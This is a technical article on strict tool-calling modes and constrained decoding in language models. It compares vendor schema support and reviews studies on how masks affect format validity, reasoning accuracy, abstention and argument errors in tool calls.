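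OpenAI's default depends on the interface. In the older Chat Completions interface, schema enforcement is off unless the developer asks for it. The newer Responses interface tries to convert the schema to a form that strict mode supports. If it can't, it falls back to what OpenAI calls best-effort function calling and marks the tool `strict: false` in the response. A developer who doesn't check that field may wrongly believe that calls to the tool are guaranteed to match the schema. Schemas are also not enforced when a fine-tuned model makes several calls in one turn.

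OpenAI lets developers supply their own grammar for tools whose input isn't JSON, and enforces it with the open-source engine LLGuidance. The company recommends keeping these grammars simple, because with a complicated one the model may produce long, repetitive text that follows the grammar but is wrong.

Google's models take tool definitions in a format compatible with OpenAPI, a standard for describing web services, according to Google Cloud's *Introduction to function calling*. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI v1 API* lists modes that control what the model can output. One forces a function call, which the developer can restrict to a list of named functions. Another, called Validated, limits the model to function calls or ordinary text.

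Forcing a model to call a tool and constraining the call's arguments are separate settings. *Strict tool calling*, from the manual of the open-source engine mistral.rs, explains that strict mode applies only if the model calls a strict tool. For example, strict mode doesn't prevent a customer service model from answering without looking up the order.

### Where the guarantee stops

A strict mode can enforce only what its grammar can express, and each company supports a different subset of JSON Schema. The limits below come from OpenAI's *Structured outputs* and Anthropic's *Structured outputs*.

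| Schema feature | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Optional fields | None, but a field can allow null | Up to 24 per request |
| `minimum` and `maximum` for numbers | Yes | No |
| `pattern` for strings | Yes | Simple patterns |
| Limits on the length of a list | Yes | Only a minimum of 0 or 1 |
| Schemas that contain themselves | Yes | No |
| Size | 5,000 properties, 10 levels deep | 20 strict tools per request |

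OpenAI's fine-tuned models support fewer schema features and can't enforce number limits, string patterns or list lengths. Both companies return an error if a developer requests strict mode with a schema they can't enforce.

The shop could use a pattern to make every order number look like A-1042, and both OpenAI and Anthropic should be able to enforce it. If the shop also caps `amount` at 450, OpenAI can build the cap into the grammar, but Anthropic rejects the schema, so the developer has to move the cap into a validator.

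Some of Anthropic's limits exist because compiling a schema can take a lot of computation. The grammar has to allow for each optional field being present or absent, so each one roughly doubles part of the grammar, and ten can make that part about a thousand times larger. Anthropic stops compiling after 180 seconds, and it can reject a schema as too complex even when the schema meets every published limit. The first request with a new schema takes longer, but Anthropic then keeps the compiled grammar until 24 hours after its last use. Changing the schema's structure triggers a new compilation, but rewording a tool's description doesn't.

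Engines can also fail less visibly, by accepting a schema and then ignoring part of it. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) tests six decoding frameworks on schemas from various sources, using three measures. Declared coverage is the share of schemas that a framework accepts. Empirical coverage is the share for which its output is valid. The compliance rate is empirical coverage divided by declared coverage. Suppose one engine accepts 95 of 100 schemas and produces valid output for 76, while another accepts 80 and produces valid output for all of them. The first has higher declared coverage, but its compliance rate is 80%, compared with 100% for the second. The second is safer for refunds, because users of the first won't know which 19 schemas to distrust.

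Even with a fully supported schema, the mask ensures only that each token is legal, not that the call is complete. If the output reaches the developer's length limit before the closing brace, the call is cut off and won't parse. Willison's *OpenAI structured outputs* quotes OpenAI's warning about a rare case in which the developer pays for a long run of valid output because the model never closes the object and stops only at the limit. For example, JSON allows any amount of whitespace between elements, and OpenAI's documentation describes JSON mode producing an endless stream of it when the prompt didn't ask for JSON.

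Refusals are another exception. When Claude declines a request for safety reasons, the refusal takes precedence over the schema. The server still returns a success status, so the developer's code has to check the stop reason to detect the refusal. OpenAI also returns refusals in a form that code can detect.

One of Anthropic's exceptions has no such signal. Claude may return an `enum` value with different capitalization from the schema's, and the response still completes normally. In Anthropic's example, the schema lists "Conversation topic 3" and Claude returns "Conversation Topic 3". The change typically affects the first letter of a word after a space, so EUR is probably safe, but multi-word refund reasons may not be. *Strict tool use* says developers need not validate and retry tool calls, but because of this exception they should still check `enum` values against the schema, ignoring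 case.

### Valid calls that are still wrong

Verma also tested enforcement on tool calls, using 40 single-function requests from the Berkeley leaderboard for each of five random seeds. Qwen3-8B produced a valid format in 84.5% of cases without enforcement and 100% with it. The share of calls that matched the answer key rose less, from 52.0% to 57.5%. Enforcement changed nothing for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose calls were already valid.

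Qwen's gain is consistent with the mask fixing the format of calls whose content was already right. Verma didn't publish the call-by-call comparison that would show whether this happened.

Valid calls that didn't match the answer key rose from about 32.5% of Qwen's outputs before enforcement to 42.5% after it, calculated by subtracting the share of correct calls from the share of valid ones. Enforcement produced nearly two extra valid but wrong calls for every extra correct one, a worse ratio than in the currency example. This doesn't lower a benchmark score, because invalid calls and wrong calls both score zero. For a shop that pays refunds, the extra correct calls may not justify the extra wrong ones unless something other than the schema checks the values.

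These are small models, and stronger ones are likely to have both fewer format errors for a mask to repair and fewer wrong values.

### When an answer schema blocks the tools

Developers often constrain the agent's final answer as well, so that other software can read it. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) describes a trade-inquiry agent that was supposed to research a buyer with its search tools and then report in a fixed JSON format. When the tools and the answer schema were both enabled, the agent stopped searching but still returned reports that matched the schema.

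To find the cause, they ran seven models under three conditions: tools without an answer schema, tools with one, and an answer schema without tools. The prompts and tool definitions stayed the same. The models had to assess a lighting importer's order for LED strips, with instructions to search the web for the company and a knowledge base for product standards.

Every model called its tools in every run when the request had no answer schema. When the schema was added, the six open-weight models (four Qwen models of 35 to 397 billion parameters, gpt-oss-20b and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super) stopped calling tools, while the one closed model, GPT-5.4-mini, still called them every time. With the schema but no tools, the models produced valid answers in every run, except for one Qwen model on vLLM, which did so in 80% of runs.

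The main comparison used only one prompt, repeated five times per condition. For the smallest Qwen model, Li and colleagues added more than 200 queries about other companies and markets, and again found no calls. A schema with only one to three fields had the same effect as a full production schema. Forcing a call through the `tool_choice` setting didn't help, and neither did fine-tuning on up to 6,000 examples.

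Li and colleagues then traced the request through the source code of SGLang, one of the two servers they used. SGLang compiled the answer schema into a mask and applied it from the first token of the response. A JSON answer has to begin with a brace, but a Qwen model opens a tool call with a tag that begins with an angle bracket, so the mask blocked the tag. Suppose the model gives the tag a probability of 99% and the brace 0.1%. If the brace is the only allowed token, rescaling raises its probability to 100%, and the model starts writing its report without searching for anything. Fine-tuning can't prevent this, because it changes only the scores that the model produces before the server applies the mask.

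The models then wrote outputs that would be hard for software to catch. gpt-oss-20b mostly returned empty lists. One Qwen model filled the field for the buyer's background with "Simulated Web Search Results". Some outputs set `need_search` to true, but no search followed. An error rate like OpenRouter's would miss all of these failures because it covers only requests in which the model made a tool call.

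Li and colleagues also propose that models may put the schema ahead of the action when they have to satisfy both. The evidence gives little reason to add this to the explanation, because a mask alone accounts for a call rate of exactly zero under every prompt and setting, whereas a preference would probably allow an occasional call. However, they showed the blocked tag only for Qwen's call format, so the same mechanism is likely but not demonstrated for gpt-oss-20b and Nemotron.

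Their workaround, which they call Transparent Two-Pass Execution, first lets the model call tools without an answer schema while the software collects the results. In the second pass, the model writes the report from those results, with the schema but without tools. In their production system, the share of sessions that both used tools and returned a valid report rose from 0% to 100%, with five to eight tool calls per session. The workaround adds a model call, so the developer pays again for the original request and all the tool results.

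A server can also avoid the conflict by applying the answer schema only to the answer. Anthropic documents that its answer grammar doesn't cover tool calls or the model's reasoning, and that developers can combine it with strict tools in one request. Li and colleagues suggest that open-source servers adopt grammars that allow a tool call alongside the JSON answer, and report to the developer when a mask blocks a tool call. Until a server does so, a developer can test for the problem by sending the same request without the answer schema and checking whether the tool calls reappear.

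## Whether constrained decoding lowers the quality of calls

Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about whether models reason worse when software forces their output into a format. That year, *Let Me Speak Freely?* by Tam and colleagues found that models solved problems less accurately in a JSON schema than in free text, according to a summary by Nguyen and colleagues. Most later work attributed the drop to the decoder's mask, which blocks tokens that would break the format. But a developer who adopts a JSON schema usually also changes the prompt to ask for JSON, so comparing free text with enforced JSON can't show which change lowers accuracy.

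Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, measured the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of enforcing it with a mask. They gave six open-weight models of 3 to 32 billion parameters problems in competition maths, graduate-level science and logic. The models answered in free text, then with a prompt that requested a format such as JSON or XML, and then with the same prompt and a mask. Requesting the format lowered accuracy by about 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by about another 1.6. In 39 of the 72 combinations of model, test and format, at least one of the two format conditions had a statistically significant effect, and in 36 of those the effect was already present without the mask.

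Asking for a formatted answer seems to make models less accurate by changing how much they write. The formatted answer was shorter than the free-form one in 71% of the comparisons, and the models most often switched from a right answer to a wrong one where the length had changed most.

Lee and colleagues counted a correct answer even if the JSON around it was broken, because they wanted to measure reasoning alone. That scoring leaves out a benefit of the mask, which raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. For most software, that gain matters far more than 1.6 points of accuracy.

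They also warn against applying their results to function calling. A format for a maths answer determines only how the model writes the answer, but a tool schema can also determine which answers are possible.

### Two studies that found large losses

In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested tool calls directly by having Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, turn 200 requests into calendar entries. Every output satisfied the schema, whether the prompt merely asked for JSON or the decoder enforced the schema. But the share of correct calls fell from 91.5% with the prompt alone to 48.0% when the decoder enforced the schema.

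Nearly all the additional errors were wrong durations. All 104 incorrect calls had the wrong duration, and 102 of them had no other error. In one case, the user asked for a 30-minute meeting and the model produced a valid entry for 180 minutes. A calendar would book that meeting without reporting an error.

Ray also gave short puzzles to three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Enforcing a schema that allowed only the final answer lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. However, many of the correct answers without enforcement came in JSON that broke the schema. The share of answers that were both valid and correct barely changed, from 12.0% to 11.0%. One of the three models, SmolLM2-1.7B, did better with enforcement. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, enforcement lowered even the share of valid and correct answers, from 39.0% to 23.7%.

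Verma ran a similar comparison on 200 school maths problems and found that enforcing JSON lowered accuracy much more for some models than others. Qwen3-8B dropped from 95.1% with requested JSON to 93.9% with enforced JSON, and gpt-oss-20b from 79.5% to 75.1%, though the 75.1% figure is noisier. Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 80.5% to 55.2%. Asking for JSON without enforcing it raised the accuracy of the first two models by 4.2 and 5.7 points and lowered Llama's by 3.4.

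This is the opposite of the result in *The Format Tax*, where the request caused most of the harm. The tests differ in difficulty, and the harm from enforcement is similar in both studies except for Llama. The disagreement therefore comes largely from that one 2024 model, which is also unusual within Verma's own results because schema enforcement made no difference to the accuracy of its tool calls.

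### A proof that the mask is harmless, and its conditions

Nguyen and colleagues prove that a mask can't make a correct output less likely. The proof holds only if the prompt, the reasoning before the output, and the set of outputs that count as correct are the same with and without the mask. Under those conditions, accuracy rises if the model gives any probability to an illegal token at any step of the correct output, and otherwise stays the same.

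The argument also applies to a model that always picks its most likely token. If its output without a mask contains only legal tokens, the mask removes only tokens it would not have picked, so the output doesn't change.

Many real comparisons break at least one of the three conditions. The one about reasoning is the easiest to overlook. If the model has to reason inside the JSON object, the mask also affects the reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues show that this could raise or lower the quality of the answer, because the constraint may remove bad lines of reasoning or good ones. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped on maths problems, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on a 2026 competition by 6.6 points.

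In another of their experiments, the prompt and the grammar conflicted. They asked four small models to label film reviews as positive or negative, then blocked those two words and allowed only substitutes such as "Good" or "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points. They present this as encouraging for content filters, since the models still got most reviews right. But the same conflict could also reduce the accuracy of tool calls if a developer changes the allowed values in a schema and leaves the old ones in the prompt.

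### What the experiments behind the proof measured

Nguyen and colleagues also compared masked and unmasked output under matched prompts, using models of up to 27 billion parameters. On school maths, and on puzzles that ask for the last letters of several names, every model did at least as well with masking as without it. The table gives the maths results for output in the form of a JSON object with one field for reasoning and one for the answer. The fourth column is the share of correct outputs divided by the share of valid ones.

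| Model | Valid JSON, no mask | Correct, no mask | Correct among valid outputs | Correct with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.5% | 17.6% | 62% | 63.4% |
| Llama3-8B | 58.7% | 42.1% | 72% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 56.7% | 91% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.7% | 85.3% | 88% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.2% | 91.2% | 93% | 91.9% |

The last two columns are almost identical. The mask made the outputs valid, and the valid outputs were about as accurate as before. This is good evidence that the mask did not harm reasoning, but the size of the benefit depends on how strictly the experimenters judged the unmasked outputs. Gemma2-9B went from 0% to 86.7% because almost none of its unmasked outputs counted as valid JSON. Two common faults across the models were JSON wrapped in a Markdown code block and JSON that came after a page of free text. An ordinary parser that tolerates extra text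 could recover the answer from either, so a developer who used one would gain much less from the mask.

A schema can help more when it includes facts about the answer, such as its length. In the letter puzzle with four names, Llama3-8B scored 53.6% when it reasoned freely and then wrote a JSON answer. Enforcing the format alone did not change the score, but requiring exactly four letters raised it to 71.0%. In one example, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then answered "oya". With the length rule, it answered "oyaa". Similarly, a pattern for order numbers could stop an agent from dropping a digit.

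None of these tests involved tool calls. Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, found that constraints made tool calls more accurate, but they tested a diffusion language model, which fills in many positions of a text at once. Tokens that would each be valid in some output can therefore combine into an invalid one. For example, "1." and ".1" are both valid numbers, but a model that picks a full stop for each position produces "..", which is not. Their method avoids this by sampling the whole draft at each step from the drafts that the schema allows. On part of the Berkeley leaderboard, it raised the accuracy of Dream-7B from 63.9% to 71.5% when the model took its most likely tokens, and from 22.3% to 69.0% when it sampled at random. The ordinary mask for left-to-right models may not produce gains this large,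 since those models seldom have a problem this severe.

### Why the large losses don't refute the proof

The mask alone can't explain the drop in Ray's calendar test, so something else must have differed between the two conditions. All 200 outputs without enforcement satisfied the schema. If the model had produced invalid calls at a rate of even 1.5%, it would have had only about a 5% chance of producing none in 200 requests. A mask that allowed every valid call would therefore have had almost nothing to block, and could not have made correct calls less likely. Yet the outputs changed a great deal, and not only for the worse. Without enforcement, seven calls had a wrong topic and no other error, and with enforcement none did.

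The prompt is a likely candidate. Ray's published template describes the meeting in a sentence and names the tool but none of its fields. A model this small could hardly have guessed six exact field names, such as `duration_minutes`, in all 200 cases, so the prompt for the unenforced calls probably also contained the schema or an example. Ray doesn't report whether the model saw the same text when the schema was enforced.

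Field order is another possibility. JSON Schema accepts an object's fields in any order, but many grammar engines require the order the schema lists. The mask can therefore block an output that satisfies the schema, which breaks the condition about accepted outputs. In Ray's schema, the duration comes after the title, date and start time, so the model may have had to generate it after different text than it would have without the mask. Field order can matter more in other tools. If a refund schema puts `amount` before a field for the calculation, the model has to write the amount before calculating it.

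A lack of room to reason probably doesn't explain the calendar result, because neither version had a field for reasoning and the two took almost the same time per call (1.63 and 1.69 seconds). It better explains the result on the arithmetic puzzles, where the schema allowed only an answer.

An engine fault is also possible. Ray ran the answer-only schema on both vLLM and SGLang, and the two Qwen models behaved similarly on both, but SmolLM2 did not. There is no such comparison for the calendar test. Replaying the 183 correct calls made without enforcement through the grammar could narrow down the cause. If the grammar rejects many of them, the cause is field order or formatting, and if it accepts them all, the cause is the prompt or the engine.

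Verma's result for Llama is harder to explain. The models ran with their separate thinking mode off, so any reasoning was part of the masked output and the proof doesn't apply. In the chapter on the experiment, Verma doesn't say whether the schema had a field for reasoning. The schema probably allowed some reasoning, since Qwen3-8B would be unlikely to solve 94% of these problems by writing only a number. Llama may have reasoned badly in that format, or had to answer before explaining.

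The method used to extract answers from the text could also contribute. In a separate experiment, Verma scored the same maths outputs with three extraction rules and got scores from 54.6% to 90.4%. An early run of the format comparison had a similar problem. Qwen3-8B scored only 27.2% in free text because its thinking mode was on and its answers hit the length limit. Verma fixed the setting before publishing.

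Nguyen and colleagues tested a closely related model, Llama3-8B, which scored 71.8% on the same kind of problem with a mask and a reasoning field. A mask therefore doesn't always lower such a model's score to 55%, but the two studies used different engines and schemas, and neither shows which difference explains the gap.

The proof shows that the mask is harmless under ideal conditions, but a developer who turns on a strict mode may also change the prompt, the field order and the room for reasoning. Accuracy can therefore fall even if the mask itself does no harm. Verma recommends measuring accuracy with and without enforcement on the model being used, and just asking the model for JSON where enforcement lowers accuracy noticeably. For tool calls, asking without enforcement is reasonable only if a validator rejects the invalid ones.

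### Declining to call a tool

An agent also has to recognise when none of its tools fits. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Janghoon Lee, 2026) studied how constrained decoding affects this decision in Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each model received 200 requests twice, once with a suitable tool among ten candidates and once with ten unsuitable ones, and had to write the name of a tool or "None".

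A grammar controls both which tokens the model can write and when it has to stop, so Janghoon Lee tested three conditions with the same prompt. In the first, the model could write up to 256 tokens freely. In the second, it could write any single line of text. In the third, it could write only one of the ten names or "None". The table gives the share of correct decisions in each condition.

| Model and language | No tool fits: free | No tool fits: one line | No tool fits: names only | A tool fits: free | A tool fits: names only |
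|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 65.0% | 59.0% | 35.5% | 26.0% | 43.0% |
| 0.6B, Korean | 64.0% | 44.0% | 63.5% | 18.5% | 38.5% |
| 1.7B, English | 77.0% | 74.5% | 50.5% | 33.8% | 45.0% |
| 1.7B, Korean | 73.0% | 61.5% | 48.5% | 30.9% | 41.0% |
| 4B, English | 57.0% | 57.0% | 48.2% | 12.9% | 72.5% |
| 4B, Korean | 58.2% | 57.7% | 59.7% | 6.0% | 68.7% |

Compared with free output, the constraint helped every model choose a tool when one was suitable, but it significantly lowered abstention in four of the six cases. The largest drop was 29.5 points, for the smallest model in English. Average accuracy across requests with and without a suitable tool rose by 7.7 points, so a developer who checked only the overall score would miss that the agent had become more likely to call a tool when it shouldn't.

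The smallest model scored 64.0% in Korean with free output and 63.5% with constrained output. Limiting the model to one line lowered its score by 20.0 points, and adding the list of names then raised it by 19.5, so a comparison without the one-line condition would have missed both effects. Janghoon Lee had predicted that the constraint would do more damage in Korean than in English, but the results did not support this.

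The gain in that Korean case doesn't show that the model's judgment improved. Across the study, the constraint turned 698 wrong abstention answers into right ones, and 545 of those had contained no readable answer without it. None of the 698 was a correct decision that the scoring rule had rejected. An unreadable line always scores zero, but a model that must choose from eleven options will sometimes choose the right one. Readable output therefore raises the score for both kinds of request, whether or not the model's decisions improve. Janghoon Lee acknowledges that a simpler explanation fits the overall pattern equally well, which is that models with more wrong answers had more to gain.

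These losses don't contradict the proof either. The scoring accepted "None" anywhere in the text if no tool's name came before it, so a sentence ending in "None" counted as correct in unconstrained output, but the grammar didn't allow such a sentence. When the mask blocks the start of that sentence, the model has to begin with one of the eleven options, and the most likely one may be a tool, just as blocking "euros" can lead the model to output USD.

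Janghoon Lee gave the models plain text to continue, without the chat template that a deployed agent would use. In a side test with the template, fewer than 2% of unconstrained outputs were unreadable, compared with 9% to 65% without it, so the constraint would have much less to repair in a real system. It could also do more harm there. With the template, the models tended to start with "tool:", which no allowed option starts with, so the constraint blocked most or nearly all of the probability for the first token. Lee didn't measure abstention under the constraint with the template.

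### Reasoning freely before a constrained call

If models do worse because they have to reason inside a format, one remedy is to let them reason first and constrain only the final call. Lee and colleagues tested two versions of this. In the first, the model answered in free text and then reformatted the answer in a second request, which roughly doubles the number of tokens. Accuracy rose by 6.8 points on average, with significant gains in 42 of 72 comparisons and losses in two. In the second, the model used its built-in thinking mode before writing the formatted answer. This raised accuracy by 9.2 points but made 11 comparisons worse.

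Nguyen and colleagues found that small models benefit most from reasoning freely before the mask is applied. On the letter puzzle with four names, Llama3-8B scored 2.0% when it had to reason inside a masked JSON object and 71.0% when the mask applied only to the answer. Qwen3.5-27B scored 93.3% and 95.7% respectively, and Qwen3-8B did slightly better inside the JSON. Ray's smaller follow-up study, with four small models, found a similar pattern. Accuracy was 26.8% with an answer-only schema, 36.5% with a field for a short explanation, and 40.7% when the model solved the problem before formatting the answer.

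Tool calls need less reasoning than maths problems, and more reasoning does not always improve them. *Brief Is Better* (Qi, 2026) tested three small models on 200 requests from the Berkeley leaderboard, each with two to four functions to choose from. The models reasoned up to a fixed token limit, then the software cut them off and asked for the call. The table gives the share of correct calls.

| Reasoning limit | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Phi-3-mini |
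|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 40.5% | 29.5% |
| 32 tokens | 64.0% | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| 64 tokens | 58.0% | 78.5% | 83.5% |
| 128 tokens | 51.5% | 36.0% | 74.5% |
| 256 tokens | 25.0% | 18.0% | 66.5% |
| 512 tokens | 22.5% | 14.0% | 57.5% |

A sentence or two of reasoning roughly doubled the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model. In the smallest model, most of the benefit came from choosing the right function more often. It chose the wrong one of the available functions in 30.5% of cases without reasoning and in 1.5% with 32 tokens of reasoning. With 256 tokens, it chose the wrong one in 28.0% of cases and named a function that didn't exist in another 18.0%. For example, it called a function for photosynthesis after a long passage on weather data.

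The decline at longer limits probably has more to do with these models than with reasoning. The two Qwen models always wrote until they reached the limit, whether or not there was anything to add. Phi-3-mini often stopped on its own, and its score stayed well above the one it got without reasoning. Qi did not test models trained to reason at length, which would be the relevant comparison for a modern agent.

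Qi also combined reasoning with a constraint that forced the model to choose an existing function but left the arguments free. After 32 tokens of reasoning, this hardly affected the smallest model but lowered the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model from 82.5% to 63.5%. All the failures were in the arguments, and some outputs ended in unrelated text. Qi suggests that inserting the function's name into the prompt, instead of letting the model generate it, changed what the model generated next. But a model computes essentially the same probabilities for the next token whether it generated the preceding tokens or received them, so the insertion probably changed the text or how it was split into tokens. A grammar covering the whole call would have prevented the unrelated text, but not necessarily the wrong values.

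Qi's alternative was a template that makes the model write a short note with the function's name and main arguments before the call. For the refund, the note might contain `create_refund`, the order and 40 euros. With this template, the two Qwen models scored 64.0% and 83.0%, about the same as with 32 tokens of free reasoning, and none of the calls used a function that didn't exist.

Asking a model to keep its reasoning short may not work. When Verma asked Qwen3-8B to reason for at most 256 tokens, it used 433 on average, and when the limit was 1,024 it used 735. A developer who needs a firm limit has to set it in the software, at the risk of cutting the reasoning off before it is finished.

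### Evidence from larger models

Lee and colleagues also tested four closed models through their vendors' interfaces. The table shows how accuracy changed when the models had to output JSON instead of free text, averaged over the maths, science and logic tests. It includes two of the larger open-weight models for comparison.

| Model | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (open) | −6.8 | −9.1 |
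| Olmo 3.1 32B (open) | −2.0 | −2.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | −5.9 | −3.3 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | +4.7 | +1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.5 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +1.9 | +4.3 |

The three newer closed models did slightly better in JSON than in free text, with or without enforcement. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether this comes from training on structured output, training in general or model size. Size alone is unlikely to explain it, because these are among their vendors' cheaper models.

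This robustness may not extend to unfamiliar formats. When OpenAI's interface forced GPT-5.4-nano to answer maths problems in XML, the model's accuracy fell by 59 points. It filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a promise to solve the problem, instead of calculating. Its predecessor handled the same task well, so Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model only on enforced JSON. Tool calls normally use JSON, but developers who write their own grammars for tool inputs could run into the same problem.

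None of these tests of closed models involved a tool call, and none covered the strongest models of late 2026. The large losses on tool calls and abstention all come from models with at most 4 billion parameters, except for Qi's 7-billion-parameter model, which used a partial constraint. Current frontier models probably lose little from strict mode, because they already write nearly valid calls and usually reason before the constraint begins. A developer can check this by sending the same requests and prompt with strict mode on and off, then separately counting correct calls, valid but wrong calls and unnecessary calls.

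## Missing, invented and wrong arguments

An argument error is a missing, unnecessary, invented or wrong value in a call, and a schema detects only some of these. For example, a strict mode can guarantee that a refund call contains a numeric amount, but not that the amount is correct.

### Five kinds of argument error

*Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sorts argument errors into five categories, based on calls made by ToolLLaMA, an open model trained for tool use. Annotators read records of the calls without a fixed list of errors, named each kind of failure they saw, and stopped when further records showed no new kinds. Three of them then refined the categories until their agreement exceeded 0.9 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

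| Category | Example in a refund call | Does a schema check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | No `currency`, or no `reason` although the customer gave one | Only the missing `currency`, because `reason` is optional |
| Redundant information | `"reason": "damaged"`, which the customer never said | No |
| Hallucinated name | `refund_amount` instead of `amount` | Yes, because the schema forbids unlisted fields |
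| Task deviation | 400 euros, or somebody else's order number | No |
| Specification mismatch | "euros" instead of EUR, or the amount as the string "40" | Yes, if the rule is in the schema and not just in the description |

Redundant information can change the result of a call. In one of Xiong and colleagues' examples, the model limits the number of results although the user set no limit. If the refund agent did this with `find_order`, it might retrieve only one of the customer's orders and refund the wrong one.

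ToolScan's taxonomy, which Albayaydh and colleagues summarize, separates wrong argument values, names and types, but has no category for missing or unnecessary arguments. A single case can also contain several kinds of error, as more than half of the failed cases did in Xiong and colleagues' later experiments.

### Causes in the request, the description and earlier results

For those experiments, Xiong and colleagues collected 600 records of correct behaviour from each of four models. They altered the inputs in 15 ways and compared the new calls with the originals. For seven of these changes, the table shows the share of cases with a task deviation, meaning a value that departs from what the task requires.

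| Change to the input | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | ToolLLaMA-v2 | Qwen2.5-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier result: field names in a different style | 19.0% | 20.2% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Earlier result: broken JSON | 19.2% | 13.5% | 3.3% | 5.8% |
| Tool description: no text for required parameters | 19.0% | 15.8% | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| Tool description: no usage examples | 20.5% | 18.5% | 11.5% | 17.8% |
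| Tool description: text from an unrelated tool | 27.8% | 26.0% | 18.7% | 11.7% |
| Tool description: wrong data types | 46.0% | 49.0% | 37.8% | 14.2% |
| User's request: first value deleted | 58.2% | 51.3% | 55.2% | 41.7% |

The published results include no control run with unchanged inputs, but the first row is a rough substitute, because writing `orderId` instead of `order_id` in a tool's result should hardly matter. The two GPT models still departed from their original calls in about a fifth of these cases, probably because their output varies from run to run. Only a higher rate is good evidence that a change to the inputs had an effect.

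Deleting a value from the request had by far the largest effect. Compared with the first row, task deviations rose by 31 to 55 percentage points, but cases of missing information rose by less than 5. The models usually filled the field with something else instead of leaving it out. Fewer than one in ten of these values closely matched the original text, so few were harmless rewordings.

Each test had a single user message, so the models couldn't ask the user a question and get an answer, though in some cases they didn't need to. A request that mentioned the "Japanese language (ja)" still made sense without the "ja" that the tool required. Sometimes a model called another tool to find the missing information, as the refund agent does with `find_order`.

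When Xiong and colleagues declared the wrong data types in the tool description, the share of calls that broke the tool's real specification rose from at most 3.3% in the first row's test to between 20% and 24%. A strict mode would not prevent these errors, because it would enforce the wrong type. Removing the text for required parameters mainly caused omissions. The share of cases with missing information rose from 0.8% to 22.2% for ToolLLaMA and from 5.2% to 15.3% for GPT-4o mini, but by only about 3 percentage points for the other two models.

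Changes to earlier tool results did the least damage, but the test set included requests that needed only one tool, and those calls may not have used an earlier result. Hallucinated parameter names stayed below 4% under every change, so Xiong and colleagues attribute them to the models rather than the inputs. All four models are now old, and current ones may be less affected by the same faults.

### Missing required arguments in long tasks

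*AgentEscapeBench* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted how often newer models left out required arguments. In its escape-room puzzles, an agent calls real functions, for example to unzip a file or calculate a checksum, and uses the results to unlock further steps. The difficulty level is the number of tools and objects in the puzzle. The table gives the average number of calls per puzzle that lacked a required argument. The last column gives the number of such calls per 100 tool calls at level 20.

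| Model | Level 5 | Level 10 | Level 15 | Level 20 | Per 100 calls, level 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5 | 3.1 | 8.7 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 9.1 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 7.5 | 13.4 | 8.9 |

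At level 20, GPT-5 and MiniMax-M2 left out required arguments more than 20 times as often per puzzle as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but for different reasons. Harder puzzles need more calls, so omissions per puzzle would rise even if a model's error rate stayed constant. Per 100 calls, GPT-5 made 12.5 omissions at level 5 and 9.1 at level 20, so it had trouble with this interface even on the easier puzzles. MiniMax-M2's rate rose from 1.0 to 8.9, which suggests that it lost track of the requirements as the puzzles grew longer. These rates are probably too low for every model, because the call totals appear to include inspections of objects, which don't need these arguments.

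Guo and colleagues ran each model once per puzzle, with 60 puzzles at each of these levels, so small differences mean little. But the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 is too large to be chance, and it shows how much OpenAI's models improved within about a year.

Strict mode should make this kind of error impossible, but it may not apply to this interface. The agent learns a tool's parameters by inspecting it during the puzzle, and its request must name the tool in a `node_id` field. This suggests that all the tools share one generic call. If so, a schema compiled in advance can't list each tool's required arguments. Developers who route many tools through one generic call lose the same protection.

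These omissions were at least visible, because the server reported what was missing. The agent could then try again, though this took an extra call.

### Wrong values outnumber wrong names and types

Karumuri, Vemula and Pegna (2026), in *Agent Seer*, found far more wrong values than wrong names or types. Their software reads an MCP server's tool schemas and generates test scenarios, each with a user's request and the tool calls that a correct agent should make. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote both, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the calls. The errors are therefore in generated reference calls rather than in a working agent's calls, though the task of filling in arguments is similar.

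The grading covered 391 records from seven servers. Only 42% had perfect arguments. Karumuri and colleagues assigned each faulty record to the aspect of its arguments with the lowest score:

| Fault | Records |
|---|---|
| Wrong value | 223 |
| Irrelevant argument | 44 |
| Wrong format | 35 |
| Wrong type | 31 |
| Missing argument | 16 |
| Wrong name | 11 |

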